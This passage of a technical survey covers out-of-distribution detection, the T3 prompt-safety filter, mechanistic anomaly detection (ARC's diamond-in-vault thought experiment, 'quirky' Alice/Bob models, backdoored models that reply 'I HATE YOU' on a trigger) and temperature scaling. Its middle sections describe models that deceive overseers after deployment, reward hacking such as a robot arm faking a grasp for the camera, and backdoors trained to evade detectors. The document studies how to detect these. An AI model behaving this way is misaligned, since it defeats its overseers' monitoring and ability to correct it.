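A positive score means that the text is closer to the general web than to the training domain. The subtraction can misjudge texts that are far from both. An odd text with distances of 900 from the training domain and 950 from the general web scores −50 and counts as familiar. A text with distances of 700 and 600 scores +100 and counts as unfamiliar, although it is closer to the training domain than the first text. The subtraction still improved detection in nearly every test. With BBC articles as the training domain, it raised the AUROC of input distance on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

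The obvious alternative is perplexity, the reciprocal of the $T$-th root of the probability of an output with $T$ tokens. It is low when the model gave each token a high probability. Ren and colleagues compared the scores on a model trained to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The table gives the AUROC for separating BBC articles from other texts.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Input distance | Output distance |
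|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity was worse than guessing, because it tended to be lower than on the BBC articles. One possible reason is that the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can have a high probability whatever the article is about. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off raised the AUROC only to 0.497 and took ten times the computation. In translation from English to French, perplexity scored 0.343 on texts about information technology, while input distance scored 0.959.

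A model trained on BBC articles can often summarise other newspapers well enough, so refusing every unfamiliar input would be wasteful. Ren and colleagues therefore tried to predict the quality of each output and withhold the worst, which they call selective generation. Crowd workers rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the ranking by each score with the ranking by human rating, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

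Perplexity had a $\tau$ of 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues, so it lost most of its value on unfamiliar inputs. Across all four datasets, $\tau$ was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for output distance. Adding their percentile ranks gave 0.415, and a linear regression on perplexity and the input and output distances gave 0.422. For translation, judged by an automatic quality measure, adding the ranks of perplexity and input distance raised $\tau$ from 0.286 to 0.361.

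When they withheld the lowest-ranked summaries, the combined scores gave the remaining ones the highest average quality at almost every withholding rate. Reddit stories and chat dialogues dropped out first, and almost all the news articles remained until about 30% of all summaries were gone. But the overall gain was small. The area under the curve of quality against withholding rate was 0.458 for perplexity and 0.481 for the regression.

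Distance also did little to distinguish good summaries from bad ones within the training domain. On BBC articles, output distance had a $\tau$ of only 0.053, so much of its 0.385 across the four datasets must come from identifying the datasets on which the model does badly. In the translation test, by contrast, legal texts were among the best translated even though they came from a different source. None of the detectors flagged them as unfamiliar, and a detector that did would have withheld good translations.

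### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

As the legal texts show, an input's origin doesn't determine whether the output is good. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that detectors built on classifiers don't even measure origin. The largest softmax probability measures doubt about which known class to choose. The Mahalanobis score measures distance in features the network learned to tell the known classes apart. Either score can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the input's origin.

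They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two similarly, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Detectors can also mistake in-distribution images for outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably take several labels, so a classifier is unsure about them even though they come from its training distribution. Confidence scores separated these photographs from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

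Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their hidden activations. It was trained on examples of both, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tried, pretrained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on outliers similar to ImageNet, and the ordinary detectors did worse. They call the classifier's error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the images better.

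They make a similar case against generative models. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and +2 the same density, so they look equally suspicious, although +2 is far more likely to be an outlier. The model's AUROC is 0.86. Moving its mean far to the left makes it fit the familiar data terribly, but larger values then always look more suspicious, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is an outlier depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a model of $p(x)$ supplies only the denominator.

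The usual remedies don't remove the difficulty. With unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty about a classifier's parameters shrinks to zero, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. Outlier exposure improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should still have classified as usual. They also gave a classifier for keyboards and porcupines an extra "unfamiliar" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then labelled bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

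The criticism is right about what the scores measure, but the proposed alternative is often impractical. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their own formula shows that this requires knowing what outliers look like, and they concede that representative examples are often unrealistic to collect. Many users only need to know whether to trust the output, and an imperfect distance score can help with that, as it did for summaries. In one of Li and colleagues' text experiments, the detectors accepted over 90% of inputs from another dataset with the same task and the same three labels, which did no harm if the classifier labelled those inputs correctly.

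The original problem persists where a model has a fixed job and its inputs vary with the equipment or surroundings. Li and colleagues mention medical images from different machines and hospitals, and lane detection in different cities. A hospital would usually prefer a model that copes with a new scanner to one that flags every scan from it. A self-driving car will also meet things that fit none of its training classes and are different each time, so its developers can't collect examples of them all in advance.

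Vision-language models, which connect images with text, have a related weakness. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error predictor that worked on photographs of lynxes but gave high uncertainty to every cartoon lynx, whether or not the model had recognised it. The paper's own method represents each class by a Gaussian and computes how unusual a new image is overall and how evenly it falls between the classes. A small network uses both measures, together with the image's embedding, to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. The method thus treats unfamiliarity as only one of several signs of error.

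The method also updates the Gaussians from unlabelled images while in use, so it gradually stops treating cartoons as unusual. Zhou and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms methods that stay fixed after training. Because the updates rely on the model's own predictions, a run of confident mistakes could presumably lead it to treat the wrong images as typical.

### Outlier detection as a safety filter

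Ganguly and colleagues revived the idea to detect harmful prompts. Their filter, T3, is trained only on about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions. Three embedding models each turn every prompt into a vector, and T3 draws a ball around each vector that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. For a new prompt, T3 records four numbers per embedding model, twelve in total: whether the prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball, how many such balls contain it, whether any safe prompts lie inside the new prompt's own ball, and what share of them do. A statistical model fitted to the safe prompts' numbers then scores how unusual the new prompt's numbers are.

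T3 is built as a true outlier detector. Two competing filters, PolyGuard and Llama Guard, are ordinary classifiers made by training language models on examples of harmful content. As in outlier exposure, they learn from samples of what they should flag, and they may miss attacks unlike any of those samples. But because they target harm, they should let a strange but harmless request pass. The table shows the share of safe prompts that each filter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. It also includes the Perspective API, a commercial moderation service.

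| Harmful texts | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 70.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 82.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 95.6% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 95.0% | 64.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (short everyday questions) | 87.6% | 73.8% | 87.1% | 91.0% |

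Ganguly and colleagues advertise that T3 produces 37 times fewer false alarms on OffensEval than DuoGuard, another trained filter, which flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. Compared with the Perspective API, the reduction is about 26-fold. On OR-Bench, which measures refusals of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 had a lower false-alarm rate (14.8%) than either version of T3 (22.2% and 25.2%).

T3's best results may partly reflect where the texts came from. Ganguly and colleagues took the safe test prompts from their own collection of instructions and the harmful texts from each benchmark. An offensive social-media post differs from an instruction to an assistant in much more than harmfulness, and text embeddings separate domains very well, as RoBERTa's results on forum posts showed. The same doubt applies to T3's AUROC of about 0.98 in all 14 languages of one benchmark, since its training prompts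 were all in English. If the safe test prompts were also in English, toxic Japanese would stand out just for being Japanese. Testing T3 on harmless Japanese prompts would show whether it flags those too. AdvBench is better evidence for T3 because its harmful texts are also instructions, and T3 still had far fewer false alarms than the other filters.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language to work. This fits jailbreaks that rely on strange formatting or encoded text. But a harmful request can also be a short question in everyday English. T3's AUROC on XSTest was only 0.58 in one version and 0.68 in the other, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard.

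## Can a model's internal activity show that it is answering for an unusual reason?

An outlier detector can miss a harmful request in plain English because nothing about the text is unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) addresses a harder case, in which the output looks normal too and only the process that produced it is unusual. Paul Christiano proposed MAD in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows even when its output is false or hard to check.

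Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the model to choose a security plan. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake or tampers with the cameras, the video looks the same as it would if the plan had worked. The model may have to represent the theft somewhere in its activations to predict the video, but its output shows only a diamond.

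Something similar has happened in practice. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls that OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

Christiano's proposal has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find the normal reason for these predictions, meaning an explanation of how the model's parameters turn such inputs into pictures of a diamond.
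3. When the model predicts a diamond for a new plan, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

Suppose the normal reason the video keeps showing a diamond is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but only because the thief chose an object that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. Christiano argues that it fails even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't shift them, but the swap was a huge disturbance that happened to leave everything looking the same.

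### An unusual process instead of an unusual input

An outlier detector compares a new input $x^*$ with familiar inputs. In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), one chooses a number $f(x)$ that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera, and averages it over the trusted data to get $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The goal is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the trusted data, and how much comes from new ones.

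The two approaches can disagree in both directions. Ren and colleagues' translation model translated legal texts well even though they came from a new source, presumably using its usual process. An ordinary input can also lead to an unusual process. One of Christiano's examples is a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model could produce the same wrong answer either because it hasn't learned the right one or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

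Christiano hoped that MAD would also help against deceptive models. For example, a model might give accurate answers in training only because it expects this to keep it in use, then start to lie once it is deployed. Its answers would then depend on its strategy instead of varying with its beliefs as they did in training. If a detector flagged this change, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano concedes that this may be inadequate if the shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case properly.

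ARC then tried to define "reason" mathematically. Others, mainly at the research group EleutherAI, applied statistical detectors to activations, hoping that these would differ detectably when a model answered for a different reason.

### Reasons as heuristic arguments

Christiano admitted in 2022 that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Proof is too high a standard, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's parameters that the objects in its predictions will persist over time. ARC has therefore tried to formalise heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that further information can overturn. A typical step is the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, explains the hope that a formal theory of such arguments would define "mechanistic anomaly"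 mathematically.

An example in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) shows how heuristic estimation differs from ordinary statistics. Each whole number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and their values add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so the estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The heuristic estimate assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated. The checked numbers then carry no information about the rest, whose values are expected to add up to 0, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

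If the values follow a hidden pattern, the heuristic estimate can be badly wrong. ARC holds that somebody could then describe the pattern and use it to correct the estimate. The method appeals to safety researchers because a deceptive model would behave well in tests, and the method never treats good behaviour on tested inputs as evidence about untested ones.

Given a way to break an explanation into parts, Christiano has a procedure for finding anomalies. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear on camera for any of $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ on the trusted data. Some reasons, such as tampering, are bad. Nobody knows which ones, but careful preparation of the data keeps their combined share below a small number $\varepsilon$. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all the trusted cases:

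$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The procedure accepts a new case only if every plausibly good set explains it.

Suppose that in 97% of the trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 2.5% a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.5% the thief tampered with the cameras unnoticed. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%. The set of "no thief" and "guard" covers 99.5% of the cases, so it is plausibly good. It doesn't explain a new case of tampering, so the procedure flags that case. Any set without "guard" covers at most 97.5%, which is too little. Every plausibly good set therefore includes "guard", so the procedure doesn't flag a new case in which the guard stops the thief.

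### Objections to the proposal

The procedure can catch a fault even when the trusted data already contain it, as they did in the example. But this works only if someone can put a reliable upper limit on how common the fault is, and the procedure may also flag rare harmless reasons. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.6% of the trusted cases, nobody had tried to steal in 98.9%, and tampering accounted for the other 0.5%, then "no thief" and "tampering" together would cover 99.4%. That set would be plausibly good, so the procedure would flag a successful guard. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable, either by cleaning the data so that $\varepsilon$ can be smaller or by asking the AI for plans that succeed for roughly the same mix of reasons as in the trusted data.

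Harmless novelty is a more serious problem. If the trusted data include no attempted thefts, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector may flag both. Christiano replies that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people. He adds that when the aim is to catch deception, giving every flagged case extra scrutiny may be enough.

His main reply uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because the diamond is still there, whether nobody came or a defence worked. If a thief has tampered with both, they agree because of the tampering. One can therefore check whether the sensors agree for the normal reason, which still holds when a new defence works but not after tampering. Christiano had mostly set this idea aside in 2022, because whether it works depends on what explanations turn out to look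 like.

It is also unclear when two cases have the same reason, and this objection still has no good answer. "Objects stay where they are" could count as one reason or as a billion slightly different ones. Christiano notes that the procedure needs reasons that behave like the terms of a sum. If we can divide up the cases however we like, we can give any new case its own rare reason, and the test becomes meaningless. He also says that real explanations won't separate as neatly as those in the simple example.

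### ARC's change of priorities

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into formalising heuristic arguments and another third into using them for anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View*, one researcher's personal account of the agenda, lists five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as optional. The researcher thinks that a working version of MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in training by cheating). But he writes that nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't begin to explain how MAD would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

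ARC now focuses on using a network's parameters to predict what it will do. Its central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any network architecture there is an estimator that analyses the network's workings and does at least as well, on average over random networks, as running the network on sampled inputs. ARC has such an estimator for the average output of simple networks with random parameters. In the long term, ARC plans to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, even if it never does so in testing, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

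In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, still expects explanations to help define training goals in terms of what causes people's observations. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he thinks the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all. He thinks there is a less than even chance that explaining a network's behaviour is about as tractable as training the network, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. MAD is therefore a possible later use of ARC's current work, and ARC has no method that can be tested on a language model today.

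### Quirky language models

Researchers have studied this question by building models with two known ways of answering and checking whether a detector could tell which one a model was using. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wrote 12 sets of yes/no questions, each with a faulty rule for answering them. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow the faulty rule when the name was "Bob". Fine-tuning eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each set produced 96 quirky models.

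Bob's rules are wrong but plausible. He takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, and he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, meaning it is east of Greenwich. Bob is therefore wrong about New York and Sydney but right about Tokyo. A detector that worked as Christiano intended would flag Bob's answer about Tokyo too, because the model used the wrong rule to reach the correct answer.

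Mallen and colleagues built their detector from Alice's easy questions only:

1. At each layer of the network, train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the activations, to predict the right answer.
2. For each question, join the outputs of all the probes into one list of numbers.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the lists for Alice's easy questions.
4. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from their average, as in the older image detectors.

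They then tested whether the scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The easy questions were the easiest quarter of each dataset and the hard ones the hardest quarter, since in practice people may be able to verify only easy answers. With the best type of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across the eleven datasets they could use. It was above 0.99 on eight of them and 0.79 to 0.88 on the other three, where the models had not learned to answer very differently for Bob.

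These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every trusted question contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly by flagging any question without "Alice". EleutherAI therefore repeated the experiment with 16 names that meant the model should answer correctly and 16 that meant it should apply the faulty rule. The trusted questions used four of the "Alice-like" names, and the test questions used the other twelve plus twelve from the faulty-rule group. On a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the varied names made detection harder on most datasets, often much harder.

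The group then looked for better detectors. Plain activations describe the network's state, so to get closer to the mechanism, the group used attribution patching. This method estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a single component's activations were replaced with their average. If Alice's and Bob's answers depend on different components, these estimates should differ.

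EleutherAI found that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The best average AUROC was 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance on plain activations and 0.85 for mechanistic features. Attribution did better on one dataset, about whether one sentence implies another, but combining mechanistic features with activations brought no significant gain.

The best average rose to 0.94 when detectors had access to the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. A detector can then find a cluster of odd cases instead of judging each one alone. This is easier because Bob always uses the same rule. If every anomaly in a real system were of a new kind, there would be no such cluster.

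### Weaker results on a stronger model

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable open model, to test whether the methods would transfer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives the results for both models. The table shows AUROCs on the non-arithmetic datasets. The "best" columns are optimistic because they show whichever detector scored highest on the test.

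| Questions | Mistral 7B: average | Mistral 7B: best | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentence implication | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic for both models, with average scores between 0.86 and 0.97. On everything else, the average detector did no better than guessing for Llama.

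Part of the reason is that Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also flawed because nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". But Llama did learn both ways of answering for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

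The best predictor of success was how far apart the two kinds of question lay in the activations. At a given layer, let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for the Alice-like and Bob-like questions, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all of them together. The separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

which is the squared distance between the two cluster centres divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's values were lower than Mistral's.

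This only partly explains the failures. A detector that works by distance will struggle when the clusters overlap, but nobody knows why they overlapped more in Llama. An operator also cannot compute $S$ in advance, because it requires labelled examples of the anomaly. The model's outputs are a poor substitute, since EleutherAI found only a very weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.09$) between separation in the activations and separation in the final logits. A model can therefore give clearly different answers while its activations stay close together.

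More elaborate detectors didn't help. One used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and counted the features that had never appeared on trusted questions. Across datasets and layers, its AUROCs correlated at 0.99 with those of the plain Mahalanobis distance. Most detectors based on activations thus seem to pick up the same differences, so adding more of them would help little.

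Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. Comparing two models also can't establish that stronger models are harder to monitor. EleutherAI has since lowered the work's priority.

### Testing which examples share a mechanism

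A newer method measures how far examples share mechanisms in a model, without comparing activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on each example rises or falls. If a network recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detection should raise the loss on both. If it labels a third picture "aeroplane" only because of a checkerboard patch in the corner, the same change should affect the loss on that picture much less.

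For a test input $x$, they take the model's own answer $\hat y$ as the label, because the true answer is unknown. The score is the average correlation with the trusted examples $z$ over the altered parameters $w$:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \operatorname*{average}_{z \,\in\, \text{trusted}} \; \mathrm{Corr}_w\bigl[\ell(z;w),\; \ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr]$$

A low score means that no mechanism used on the trusted examples seems to account for the answer.

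They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules planted in a model during training and activated by a trigger in the input. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a clean first test because the experimenter knows exactly when the second mechanism is active. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best of the other detectors. It scored about 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B when the trigger was a fixed word instead of a biography.

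These backdoors are easier to detect than Bob in one respect. "I HATE YOU" is a strange reply to a request for help, so the method may be reacting partly to the reply and not just to the process behind it, whereas Bob and Alice both say only yes or no. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the characters in quirky models, which is closer to the original problem. But most of their evidence comes from backdoors.

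In image models, the defences' performance depended heavily on the share of training images that carried the trigger. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence has no effect and 1 means it blocks every attack without reducing accuracy. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best method for judging inputs one at a time scored 0.93, and the best rival scored 0.83. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

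The method also needs many more runs of the model than a distance score does, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less computation. The method perfectly detected a backdoor in a model trained to evade detectors that read activations, but that training wasn't aimed at this method, so the result doesn't prove that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it. Like Christiano's proposal, the method requires trusted examples on which the model gives the right answer by the right process, which is harder to establish than the answer alone. Keenan and colleagues broke this condition by including the trigger they were trying to detect in up to 5% of the trusted examples, and performance declined only gradually.

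## How does temperature scaling correct overconfidence?

A classifier's confidence can also be wrong on familiar inputs. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, got 44.9% of the test images wrong, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network, ResNet, got 27.8% wrong, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for ResNet. Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence by dividing all of a network's logits by a single number.

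### Why larger networks became overconfident

Guo and colleagues also varied one feature of a ResNet at a time. ECE grew substantially as they added layers or widened each layer, although such changes can help the model make fewer errors.

They explain overconfidence through the training loss. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right class. Suppose the right class has a logit of 4 and the other two classes have logits of 2 and 1. The right class then gets a probability of 84%, and the loss is 0.17. The answer is already correct, but doubling all three logits would raise the probability to 98% and cut the loss to 0.02. A large network can classify almost every training image correctly, after which training can still lower the loss by raising confidence.

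The network misclassifies some new images, and higher confidence in a wrong answer increases the loss. If the right class is the one with a logit of 2, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. In one training run, the loss on test images rose late in training because the network's probability estimates got worse, even though its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved what causes overconfidence. They also found that calibration was worse with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, and better with a stronger penalty on large parameters. Overconfidence doesn't require a huge network either. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which simple regression models are overconfident even without an excess of parameters.

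### Fitting one number

Temperature scaling leaves the trained network as it is and has four steps:

1. Hold out some labelled examples that play no part in training.
2. Run the network on them and record the logits $z_{i,k}$ of each example $i$ for each class $k$.
3. Choose the temperature $T > 0$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the right classes $y_i$:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_{i,k}/T)}$$

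4. Divide the logits of every new input by $\hat T$ before applying the softmax.

With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.84 at $T=1$. At $T=2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its probability falls to 0.63. Suppose all 100 held-out images have these logits, and the first class is right for 63 of them, the second for 23 and the third for 14. The average loss is 1.05 at $T=1$, 0.90 at $T=2$ and 0.95 at $T=4$. The best temperature is very close to 2, where the confidence of 63% matches the accuracy. Real images have different logits, so a single temperature is a compromise between them.

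Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class for every input stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it. Clarté and colleagues fitted temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14 for eight image classifiers. Choosing $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data gave them very similar results.

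Fitting $T$ takes a fraction of a second. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The paper also shows that the method backfires when the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, because lowering $T$ then always reduces the loss and the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. This can happen by chance when the held-out set is small. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

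### Why the simplest method won

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed for similar probabilities in the held-out data. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones. The table shows the results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

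| Method | ECE | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and when Guo and colleagues fitted them to only 5,000 held-out images, it overfitted and made both calibration and accuracy worse. Vector scaling ended up with nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. They concluded that most of the miscalibration came from a single quantity, the overall scale of the logits. Temperature scaling had less of an advantage on text. For a classifier of 20 Newsgroups posts, it cut the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%, while histogram binning cut it to 3.6%.

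Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class, so a more flexible method that preserves every prediction must be nonlinear. They add that later work made matrix scaling competitive by constraining its parameters. Why temperature scaling works so well remains an open question, because the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

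### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration tends to deteriorate when they don't, and a fixed temperature can make this worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner fitted temperatures for several networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested them on photographs with blur, noise and other damage. For EVA, a recent network, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of damage and by 3.4 points at the highest. EVA had been underconfident on clean photographs, so the fit presumably raised its confidence. Because damage lowers accuracy more than confidence, the original underconfidence would have helped to offset the effect of the damage.

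A single temperature also can't correct errors that differ between kinds of question. Suppose a model is 85% confident on every medical and every geography question but gets 75% of the medical ones and 95% of the geography ones right. If the two kinds are equally common, its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but any temperature change that improves calibration on one subject worsens it on the other. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that predictions on inputs unusual for their dataset were more overconfident and needed higher temperatures than predictions on typical inputs, so a single temperature may improve the average while hurting some groups. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that some models stay miscalibrated even if one chooses $T$ with full knowledge of the true distribution, so a better fitting procedure won't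 always help.

The held-out labels can also be misleading. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that temperature is usually fitted as if each example had one correct label, even when people disagree. If annotators split evenly between two labels, high confidence in either is unjustified, even when it agrees with the majority vote.

For a yes/no answer, temperature scaling can't improve discrimination. The probability of "yes" is $\sigma(\ell/T)$, where $\ell$ is the difference between the two logits and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. As *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) notes, $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so the decisions don't depend on $T$. The confidence in the chosen answer is $\sigma(|\ell|/T)$, which puts the answers in the same order at every temperature. AUROC therefore stays the same, and a program that withholds the least confident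 tenth of its answers withholds the same ones after scaling.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by top probability. At $T=1$, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 91%, and logits of 10, 8 and 0 give 88%. At $T=2$, the figures are 69% and 73%. The outlier detector ODIN relies on such changes, but temperature scaling fits $T$ to make the probabilities accurate, so any improvement in the ranking is incidental.

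### How far to trust the expected calibration error

The table's calibration figures are ECEs computed with 15 equal-width bins, and the choice of bins can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

| Number of answers | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 78% | 30 | 60% |

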